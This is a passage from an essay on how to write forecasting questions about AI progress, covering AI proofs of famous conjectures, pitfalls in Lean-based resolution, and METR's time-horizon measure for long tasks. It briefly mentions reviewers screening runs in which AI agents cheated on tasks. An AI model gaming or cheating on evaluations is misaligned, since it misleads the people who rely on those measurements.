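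Most questions also name a problem that people posed, so they don't test whether AI can choose what to prove, which is part of a mathematician's job. A 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues included a more demanding milestone, which required AI to routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in the top mathematics journals of the time, and to come up with the theorems as well. The autumn's proofs are strong evidence that AI can prove publishable theorems, and after 372 problems in one day, it is at least arguable that it can do so routinely. But people had posed the problems, so the results are much weaker evidence about whether AI can choose a theorem worth proving. The 27% of cases in which OpenAI's model settled only part of a problem are a little different, because whoever picked the special case partly chose the theorem.

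Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed AI researchers again in 2019 and found that they expected many AI milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. A survey question can use a word like "routinely" because nobody has to rule later on whether the milestone was met. A forecasting question needs a number, such as five papers in named journals within a year, each proving a statement that the AI proposed.

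### Measuring importance

The easiest way to measure importance is to use an existing list of problems. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) considers the rate at which people and machines solve problems from several such lists, including Hilbert's, the Millennium problems, Smale's and Ben Green's 100 open problems, but treats this as a crude measure. The great advantage of a list is that nobody can change it afterwards to suit the answer.

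Accepting any problem on a long list weakens a question, because the easiest problem on the list sets the real threshold. Matthew Barnett's market on Manifold, *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?*, counts a conjecture as important if it appears on the Open Problem Garden website, on Clay's list, or in Richard Guy's book *Unsolved Problems in Number Theory*. Clay's problems are among the hardest in mathematics, but the other two sources hold hundreds of problems, many of them known only to specialists.

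Some arithmetic shows how much the length of a list matters. Suppose an AI has the same independent chance *q* of solving each of *n* problems. The chance that it solves at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October release and claimed full solutions to roughly 234, so *q* was about 0.06. At that rate, an AI would have a 6% chance of solving a single problem, a 46% chance of solving at least one from a list of ten, and a 95% chance with a list of fifty. Some problems are surely much easier than others, which raises the figures for the lists, but a common cause behind the AI's failures would lower them.

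Question writers can also let journals decide, for example by requiring publication in the *Annals of Mathematics*, whose editors accept only results they consider major. This provides free expert judgement, but resolution has to wait for referees and may depend on the journal's attitude to machine-made work. Barnett's market has a much lower standard, an impact factor of at least 1.0. An impact factor measures how often, on average, other papers cite a journal's articles, so a judge can learn little from it about any one theorem.

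djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results and about a quarter of human results over the past decade.

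Mention counts don't depend on one compiler's taste, and a question writer can freeze the ranking on the day a question opens. But the counts favour old problems, problems from large fields that publish a lot, and conjectures that other papers assume to be true, such as the Riemann hypothesis. The last bias is arguably useful for a question about importance, because a proof makes those papers' results unconditional.

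Language models can produce a ranking too. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) combines models' pairwise comparisons of problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October results covered 90 of the 500. ProofAtlas warns that its ranking is not an expert consensus. The ranking also gives OpenAI's models as much weight as any others, so if a forecasting question relied on it, those models would help judge the importance of OpenAI's own results.

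Asking about a single named problem avoids most of this. For questions about progress across mathematics, a count works better than "any", for example at least 50 of djbinder's top 100 by a given date.

### How much people helped

OpenAI's mathematicians directed the Navier–Stokes agents, but that could mean anything from setting the task to suggesting a method. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs in the October papers. Readers can't tell how much help the model had with the others, though they can check whether those proofs are correct.

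Alpöge has given more detail. In a letter quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes a joint effort whose balance changed over time. He had been trying to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy" setting, and he found the right place to apply them to the real problem. Then, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe". His main example is Claude's suggestion to repeat a construction called a theta lift about √*X* times for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*. He says there were tens of such moments.

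The letter's timeline of advances begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. So the proof has at least three contributors: Alpöge, Claude and an OpenAI system whose published work they could build on. Anyone writing a question that requires "an AI" to prove a theorem alone has to specify whether it may use another AI's published theorem. This should be allowed, since human mathematicians use published theorems all the time.

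Barnett tried to define the AI's share of the work by requiring it to find the primary breakthrough autonomously. It must also be possible to summarise that breakthrough in 5,000 words and 2,000 mathematical symbols. The summary must contain enough that a mathematician in the field, given it a few years earlier, would probably have solved the problem within a year without any AI more advanced than those of 2015.

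This is a clever way to separate insight from labour, and it would exclude a program that only checked a billion cases. But it works only if a great proof depends on one idea that can be stated briefly. If the Riemann proof needed tens of surprising steps, a 5,000-word summary might not have been enough for anyone to finish it in a year, and the AI would fail the test because it had contributed too much. Judges would also have to imagine what a mathematician in 2020 might have done with a document that didn't exist.

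Instructions are easier to judge than ideas. A question can require the developers to publish everything people told the system during the work, and can limit what people may tell it. For example, they might be allowed to choose the problem, supply published papers and tell the system to keep going, but not to suggest a step in the argument. Under that rule, the Riemann proof fails, and the Navier–Stokes proof could pass if OpenAI published its prompts. Some forecasters will think it perverse to exclude the year's most famous result. A separate question that depends only on whether an AI supplied an essential step would suit them better.

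### What a Lean clause must demand

Three of the October papers had to be withdrawn because of a sign error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, reports that none of them came with Lean code. A formal proof would have exposed the error. But a forecasting question needs more than the condition "the proof must be checked in Lean," which guarantees little, as a company had already shown at the start of September.

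AIX Global Innovations claimed on 30 August to have solved all six remaining Millennium problems with about $60,000 of rented quantum computing. Two days later it released a Lean package that was supposed to prove it. PostQuantum's *AIX Global Innovations Claims to Have Solved All Six Millennium Prize Problems* went through the package and found no solution to any of them:

- The entries for the Riemann hypothesis, Yang–Mills, Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer, and P versus NP were conditional. Each proved that the conclusion follows from certain premises, and left the premises unproved.
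- The Navier–Stokes entry was a definition. It stated what someone would have to prove, but did not prove it.
- The Hodge entry combined two short lists of numbers to get a third. The arithmetic was right, but it has almost nothing to do with the Hodge conjecture.

AIX correctly emphasised that Lean reported no unproved axioms in any of the six. But Lean's axiom report lists only the foundational assumptions behind a proof, not the premises in the theorem's own statement. If *T* is the Riemann hypothesis and *H* is some other claim, Lean will certify "if *H*, then *T*" without any evidence for *H*. It will even certify "if *T*, then *T*". A clause that forbids unproved assumptions therefore has to exclude extra premises as well as extra axioms.

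The formal statement of a theorem can also be wrong. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false, and a forecaster who relied on it would be betting on a proof that cannot exist.

Errors in the other direction are more dangerous because they make the formal version of a famous problem easy. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements, went through several corrections in 2026. Its version of the Hodge conjecture was about objects that, as defined, had no points, so it was vacuously true. An encoding mistake in its version of P versus NP put every problem in NP, which would have made P ≠ NP easy to prove.

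The Navier–Stokes entry had a different flaw. The collection once offered "A or B or C or D" as a single target, which can be proved without any fluid dynamics, just as one can prove that a coin is either fair or unfair without tossing it. A question writer has to require a proof of one particular alternative.

For some problems, checking the formal statement is itself a research project. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that, as far as Xena could tell, no person had checked carefully. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check because it was already in Mathlib and experts had examined it long before anyone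 had a proof.

Lean code can also prove something other than the result in the paper it accompanies. About 290 of OpenAI's October theorems came with code, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a careless resolver could easily have taken "comes with Lean code" to mean "proved in Lean".

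Lean's kernel, the part that accepts or rejects a proof, can itself have bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding them. Since October, Lean has come with four extra kernels, so anyone can recheck a proof with programs that are unlikely to share a bug. Claude wrote one of these kernels under close human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is sound.

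The Lean and Mathlib communities used four criteria for the Riemann proof, and a question writer can adapt them:

1. The question names a formal statement in advance, and experts in both Lean and the subject have checked it.
2. People other than the author have compiled the code.
3. A comparison tool confirms that the proved theorem is exactly the named statement, with no added premises.
4. Several independently written checkers accept the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

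The Riemann proof met these criteria in about a day, with dozens of people lending computers. An obscure result might not attract such help. Xena describes an attempt to compile Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran out of memory and needed a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores. A question should therefore allow a few months for checking and specify who will pay for it.

### Why Clay's prize is still open

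A proof can pass all of these tests and still be years away from a Millennium Prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* requires a solution to appear first in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win "general acceptance in the global mathematics community", which Clay judges at its discretion from books, articles, conferences and awards. Clay decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people to examine the solution only after these conditions are met.

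If a journal had published the Riemann proof on 4 December 2026, Clay could not have awarded the prize before 4 December 2028. Unless Clay changes its rules, a question about whether it will award the prize for an AI-assisted proof by the end of 2027 is already certain to resolve no, however good the mathematics. The rules provide for awarding prizes to persons and "their heirs", so a question about whether an AI will win the prize would probably also resolve no, whatever its deadline. Clay is also an awkward resolver because it keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years and doesn't have to explain its decisions.

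The Clay Mathematics Institute's public statements have been warm but careful. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled". On 4 December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and predicted an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding".

The word "required" is surprising because the 2018 rules call for publication, examination and general acceptance but never mention understanding. In December Clay explained that broad acceptance "flows from understanding". That is a reasonable reading of rules written when mathematicians accepted a proof by working through it. But forecasters could not have found this interpretation in the rules beforehand, and it matters a great deal for a proof that software has verified but no person has yet read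 in full.

### Does understanding belong in the test?

Clay's answer follows from its purpose, which is to deepen human understanding of mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) argues more practically in *The Mathocalypse* that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's October results, they could use them to do new things, some of which would have practical value. On this view, people get only a small part of what they wanted from a proof that nobody understands.

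People who use formal proofs to check software commonly take the opposite view. Langley (2026) argues in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, the contents of the proof are in theory irrelevant and "only its existence matters". A programmer just wants to know that the code works. This attitude suits forecasting questions about what AI can do quite well, even though it is a bad fit for mathematics as a whole, where the argument is often more valuable than the result. For the forecast, the AI has shown the ability on the day the checkers accept its proof.

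Requiring human understanding would mostly measure how fast mathematicians can read, and also how well AI can explain. Within two days of Alpöge's announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft is incomplete. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered claims, which it doesn't prove outright, and takes what it needs from the Lean code. But a shortened version of the Lean proof was available for checking by 25 November, and Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler. Aaronson concedes that people could leave the understanding to AI as well, though he would rather they didn't.

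It is better to ask separately when an AI will prove the theorem and when a journal will publish an account of the proof that people can follow. A single question would hide the gap between the two dates.

### Four existing questions

Forecasters had been answering questions about AI and theorems for years before the autumn. On Metaculus, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) stood at 38% in November 2025, with 230 forecasters. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is similar but also requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result. Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* is about articles in the *Annals of Mathematics*.

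Barnett's market has the longest list of conditions. Besides the tests of importance and autonomy described above, a peer-reviewed and indexed journal must publish the proof and attribute it explicitly to an AI. The article must explain why the AI's discovery was necessary, how it was new and what difference it made. Six months must then pass without a retraction or a fatal error.

| Question | Forecast before the proofs | Effect of the autumn's proofs | Clause that decides |
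|---|---|---|---|
| isinlor: next Millennium problem solved by AI | 38% (November 2025) | Yes, if a Lean check is enough; otherwise it waits for journals or Clay | "Solved" |
| Metaculus: independent AI, peer-reviewed journal | Median December 2035 (June 2026) | Online release is not enough; Navier–Stokes is the stronger candidate | Publication, then "operating independently" |
| Metaculus: program as *Annals* author | Median May 2030 (January 2025) | None directly | "Listed as an author" |
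| Barnett: any important conjecture before 2030 | 71% (July 2025) | Navier–Stokes cannot qualify before March 2027, nor Riemann before May 2027 | Publication and six months, then the short breakthrough |

The word "next" also matters in isinlor's question. The Navier–Stokes result came first, and people appear to have done less of the mathematics for it than for the Riemann proof. If judges wait for Clay, however, the order could change, because Clay might accept the Riemann proof first. The question is scheduled to resolve at the end of 2034, which leaves enough time for Clay's two-year wait.

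The extra conditions in the "operating independently" question seem to have changed the forecasts a lot. In November 2025 its median date was June 2035, while the median for *anyone* solving the next Millennium problem was September 2031. Part of that gap must reflect the chance that a human would solve one first. Oddly, the "operating independently" median moved later, from March 2034 in January 2025 to December 2035 in June 2026, while AI was improving quickly at mathematics. With only about 20 forecasters, a few people joining or leaving could explain the shift.

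The *Annals* question has the least to do with mathematical ability, because forecasters are predicting an editorial decision. An AI could prove every theorem in an issue, and the question would still be open if the journal refused to print the AI's name. Under a more relaxed policy, the journal could have settled the question years ago by naming a program that made a modest contribution.

Barnett's market could also fail for a reason unrelated to the AI's ability. It relies on the published article to explain why the AI's idea was necessary, but mathematicians don't write papers with a prediction market's criteria in mind. If the article credits the AI in a single sentence, the judge must choose between applying the criteria literally and following their purpose. The clauses were sensible precautions against false claims when a journal's referees were the best available check, but for a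 result in the position of the Riemann hypothesis, they now mainly add delay.

### A draft for the next problem

P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one that a computer can solve quickly. It is a convenient test case, because it is famous enough to need no further measure of importance and has exactly two possible answers. A question about it might read:

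> Will an AI system settle P versus NP by 31 December 2028 (UTC)? The question resolves yes if someone publishes a Lean proof of either P = NP or P ≠ NP by the deadline. The proof must match one of two formal statements, which two named complexity theorists and a Lean expert approved before the question opened. It may add no premises and may use only Lean's three standard axioms. At least two independently written checkers must accept it by 30 June 2029. No complete proof may have been public before the AI's work began. People may choose the problem, supply published mathematics and tell the system to continue, but may not suggest any step of the argument. The developers must publish all the instructions they gave. The proof need not appear in a journal, win a prize or come with a readable explanation. If the approved statements turn out to be faulty, the three experts may correct them, but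 only to restore the meaning of the original problem.

The last sentence lets the experts correct the statement, because of the errors in the public collection of Millennium statements. Without it, a proof of a faulty statement could resolve the question yes, or a real solution could fail to match the statement. This gives the experts some discretion, and a forecaster has to trust them not to use it to win their own bets.

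The rule on human help is the weakest part. Developers could leave a hint out of the published record. A company that wants to protect its methods might publish nothing, and the question would then resolve no even if the AI had succeeded. A question writer who mainly wants to know whether the problem will be solved could drop the rule and accept any proof whose human authors say an AI supplied an essential step. That version would be more likely to resolve yes, and the difference between the two forecasts would show how much people expect mathematicians to contribute.

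## Questions about work that lasts for days

People who say that AI will soon carry out plans lasting several days may have any of three things in mind:

- a task that would take a skilled person several days;
- a system that keeps working for several days;
- a plan that survives setbacks, such as a supplier who cancels or an early mistake that comes to light late.

A system can manage one of these things and fail at another: running for days, completing a task that would take a person days, and coping with setbacks. Suppose an agent spends a week filing the invoices that reach a company's inbox. It has run for days, but it has not done a long task, because a clerk would need only two minutes for each invoice. If the biggest supplier changes its invoice layout on Wednesday and the agent misfiles everything afterwards, it has also failed to cope with a setback. Another agent might take forty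 minutes to write a program that would take a person three days. That is a long task by the human measure, but it is no evidence that the agent could keep a project on course for a week.

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure, covers only the length of the task. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warns that the time horizon is not how long an AI can work alone.

### How the time horizon works

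METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to the project, like a recent hire. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in two hours and eight hours make a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate.
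2. An AI agent attempts every task several times. METR now makes six attempts, while Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight for the original tests. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon.

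If *t* is the length of a task, *h* the 50% horizon and *k* the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ).

The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h*, and 80% when (*h*/*t*)ᵏ = 4. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted when they came out. So (137/25)ᵏ = 4, which makes *k* about 0.81. The curve then gives these predictions:

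| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 80% figure is so much shorter because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Halving a task's length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by only about 1.8, so the length must be halved about two and a half times to raise the odds from even to four to one. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% figure because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

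A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on the model for those.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined how AI success varies with the time a task takes people, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes it hard to write a good question about a weaker model's 80% horizon. If the model succeeds on about 80% of tasks throughout the 2-to-30-minute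 range, a tiny change in its results could move that horizon from 2 minutes to 30.

Long time horizons are hard to measure because there are few long tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which companies train their models on anyway.

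A question about whether a model's time horizon will exceed ten hours should specify whether the central estimate is enough to resolve it as yes. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel what METR's 80% horizon would be on a fixed date and when it would reach a given value.

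| Group | Median forecast for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Median year for 8 hours at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The median expert forecast growth from a baseline of 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours in the roughly 8.4 months left in the year. That is 1.18 doublings (log₂ 2.27), or one about every 7 months, which matches METR's long-run trend for 2019 to 2025.

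The experts' two answers don't fit together well. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes 1.23 doublings. At one doubling every 7 months, the horizon would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027. The median answer of 2030 implies a doubling time of between two and a half and just over three years. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, and the two medians may come from different people. Still, quoting only the 2030 figure would have made the panel sound far more sceptical than its December forecast did.

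On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The record had doubled in 18 days, but models had not improved that fast. METR publishes results only when it finishes testing a model, and it did not yet have a figure for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The answer to a question about METR's highest published figure therefore depends partly on when METR finishes its tests.

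By the autumn, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours at 50% success on METR's new, harder tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. This can't be compared directly with the panel's forecasts, which were for 80% success, so the relevant figure is still the 3 hours 6 minutes from May.

Two rough calculations give widely different estimates of the 80% horizon in November. If the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons still held, 27 hours at 50% would mean about 5 hours at 80%. If May's 80% figure had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 11 hours. Both estimates are above all three groups' medians, which were almost certainly too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that LEAP's experts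 had already underestimated progress on a test of hard programming problems. They expected a best score of 14% in 2026, and a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for the 50% horizon are harder to score. In January 2026 her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

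The published figure of 27 hours is close to the forecast she withdrew and far from the one that replaced it. But METR measured it on new tasks, whereas her March forecast was about software tasks like those in the old set. Nobody knows what horizon the best models would have on a longer set of the old type, so the March forecast may never be scored.

### When the test changes during the question

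METR had little choice but to change its tasks, because tasks that take a working day provide little evidence about work that takes a week. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to the February progress report from METR (2026). METR also warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on the task set it was using by May.

Each revision METR makes could put the resolution of an open question in doubt. In January it moved to a larger set of tasks, in March it corrected an error in its calculations, and in November it published results on the new, harder tasks. Suppose the question is whether the longest 80% horizon will exceed four hours by the end of the year. If the leading model's horizon were three and a half hours on one set of tasks and five on another, two honest resolvers could give opposite answers.

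The choice of tasks can affect a model's measured time horizon more than a year of progress does. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on large software tasks whose results are easy to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's set. Its author had expected a factor of about 4, and thinks a factor well over 100 is plausible. If a revised set included more of these tasks, every model's measured horizon would grow even if no model had improved.

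The trend in time horizons seems to change less under revision than the horizons themselves. When METR (2026) combined its January results with the old estimates for early models, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR handles human completion times, for example by including people who failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

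That factor equals 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at METR's recent rate and more than eight at the old one. A milestone expected in October could therefore fall before or after a December deadline depending on who METR hired to do the timing.

To guard against a change in the task set, a question's author can name the version and use the last figure published for it, although this works badly once the set is too easy to measure the best models. The question can instead include a rule for converting between versions. For example, if METR has tested five models on both sets, the resolver can take the median ratio between their old and new horizons and apply it to the latest model. That ratio may not hold for better models, but forecasters would know the rule in advance. Asking about the doubling time is safer still, if that is what the author wants to know.

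### Simulated businesses, games and weddings

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions. Plans that last for days usually depend on other people, who change their minds.

A simulated business puts some of this back by giving the model starting capital and making it deal with suppliers, prices and customers for months of simulated time. Deliveries may arrive late, and a wrong stock count in the second week can spoil every later order. The final bank balance provides an objective score. But a simulated month may pass in minutes, so "ran a business for six months" could describe an afternoon of computing. Results can also vary widely between runs, so a question should fix the number of runs and specify whether the typical balance or the worst one counts, because a good typical balance can hide runs that ended in bankruptcy.

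*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 80,000 Hours' review of the year's evidence, has a chapter headed "AI still struggles to run a business", which agrees with Cotra's view of Opus 4.5 and vending machines at the start of the year. A 27-hour horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't show that a model has business sense.

Cotra's January forecasts included two planning tasks that most people could judge. She thought that by the end of 2026 an AI could probably organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, but probably not a typical wedding for 100. The party involved finding a date, sending invitations, tracking replies, and ordering decorations and food that suited the guests' diets, all within a budget. The wedding would also need a venue, a seating plan and negotiations with caterers and photographers. She was about 80% confident in each forecast.

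These are good examples because they are hard for reasons other than the hours of work involved. A wedding might take a person a few dozen hours to plan, but those hours are spread over months, and a florist can drop out at any point. As they stand, the examples make poor forecasting questions, since few couples would let an AI plan their wedding as a test. Where a trial was impractical, Cotra planned to rely on the judgment of well-informed friends, which is a private version of having a panel resolve the question. A stricter version could use 20 birthday parties, each with an actor who cancels an order three days before the party.

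Games are easier to repeat. Cotra expected AI to play Pokémon, or a game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. She did not expect it to match a top player's win rate at *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that was about to come out. Her conditions are worth copying. She ruled out special training for the game and, for Pokémon, any scaffold (the software that connects the model to the game) that gave more guidance than an existing public one. Without a limit on the scaffold, programmers could write one that stores the map and goals and does most of the planning.

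She also gave a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and see progress slow by less than 25%. That criterion is clear to forecasters, but no company is going to dismiss its technical staff to test it.

### Real projects

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. It translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days while one engineer supervised. A question about whether AI can rewrite a program of half a million lines within two weeks would resolve yes on this evidence, unless the question ruled out human correction.

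A port is also an unusually favourable kind of project, because the old program defines what the new one should do and engineers can run the two side by side to find differences. Cotra mentions similar successes with a web browser, a compiler and a large game, all tightly specified. Redwood Research found horizons about 20 times as long on this kind of work.

Another reason Cotra is cautious about the word "long" is that she suspects most projects of many months are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks. One person has to debug a failing test from start to finish because each step depends on the last, but a month-long project usually divides into parts that different people can work on at once. METR already applies this reasoning to simple cases, counting a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

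If that is right, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to see the whole might take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so that work that divides easily no longer counts as long. This measure would suit a forecasting question, but timing whole teams would be even more expensive than timing individuals.

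Everyday work produces much lower estimates than ports do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that the 80% horizon on METR's trend was 26.7 hours at the start of September. By his calculation, that is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

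Naam's 26.7 hours is easy to confuse with METR's 27, but his figure is for 80% success, and he extrapolated it from an index of other benchmarks. If the 80% horizon was about 5 hours, the gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's work is about 25-fold. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, the gap is very large, and Redwood Research also thinks horizons are shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's set.

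Other tests had similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

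METR (2026) had seen signs of this in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and the tasks were too easy to establish its upper limit. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

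The Bun port and the 12-minute figure can both be accurate, because the tasks were chosen differently. Engineers pick a port because they expect it to work, and they are more likely to write about it if it does. OpenAI's figure covers whatever its staff needed. A question about "a project lasting at least a week" will resolve yes on the first published success, however many attempts failed. To learn what AI can usually do, the question writer has to choose the projects before any system tries them.

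### A draft question

The longer a plan is, the more depends on recovering from errors. Suppose a plan has five stages and a system gets each stage right 80% of the time. If any mistake is fatal, the plan succeeds 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the system notices and repairs half its mistakes, each stage ends well 90% of the time and the plan succeeds 59% of the time. With nine mistakes in ten repaired, the figure is 90%. A test without setbacks could easily miss the difference between these systems, so the draft builds them in:

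Will an AI system reliably complete week-long software projects by 31 December 2028 (UTC)? The question tests whether AI can adapt during long work when circumstances change. It uses 40 unpublished five-day projects, chosen before the question opens. On the second and fourth days of each project, the client sends a change that makes some of the finished work wrong, and one of the files supplied at the start contains an error that nobody mentions. At least two skilled engineers, new to the project and facing the same setbacks, must have finished each project, in an average of 35 to 50 working hours. The AI system gets one attempt at each project and must complete at least 32. A project is complete if it passes hidden automatic checks and two engineers who do not know who did the work would both accept it. A person playing the client may answer questions about what the client wants, but may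 not suggest a method, point out a mistake or restart the system. The computing for a project may not cost more than an engineer's wages for the same work. In December 2028 a named testing group tests the public system that ranks highest on a named index, and publishes the result by 31 March 2029. If the group cannot do this, a named substitute has until 30 September 2029 to test the same system. If neither tests it, the administrators annul the question.

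The five-day schedule requires the system to return to its own earlier work. It may finish the first day's part in ten minutes, but it can't know on Monday what the client will want on Thursday. The question includes the two engineers' verdict because METR found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it.

A system that completes 70% of such projects in the long run would pass 11% of the time, one that completes 80% would pass 59% of the time, and one that completes 90% would pass 98% of the time. The draft tests only one system because testing more would raise the chance of a lucky pass. If the group tried five systems that each complete 70%, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 44%.

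The main drawback is the cost. Two engineers working for 40 hours on each of 40 projects is 3,200 hours of skilled labour before any AI has begun, so only a well-funded group could run the test. Ten projects with a pass mark of eight would cost a quarter as much, but a system that completes 70% of such projects would then pass 38% of the time.

A forecaster could begin with METR's trend. At GPT-5's ratio, 40 hours at 80% corresponds to about 220 hours at 50%, which is three doublings from November's 27 hours. Models would reach that in the autumn of 2027 at the recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling, or in the late summer of 2028 at the old rate of 7 months. Both dates are before the deadline. But 40 hours is more than seven doublings from the 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's data, and models starting from there would not reach it until early 2029, even at the faster rate. The probability therefore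 depends mostly on whether the 40 projects are more like METR's tasks or more like a working week at OpenAI. They will probably be much more like the working week, because the client changes the order twice and engineers can reject the result.

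## Questions about novels and other long fiction

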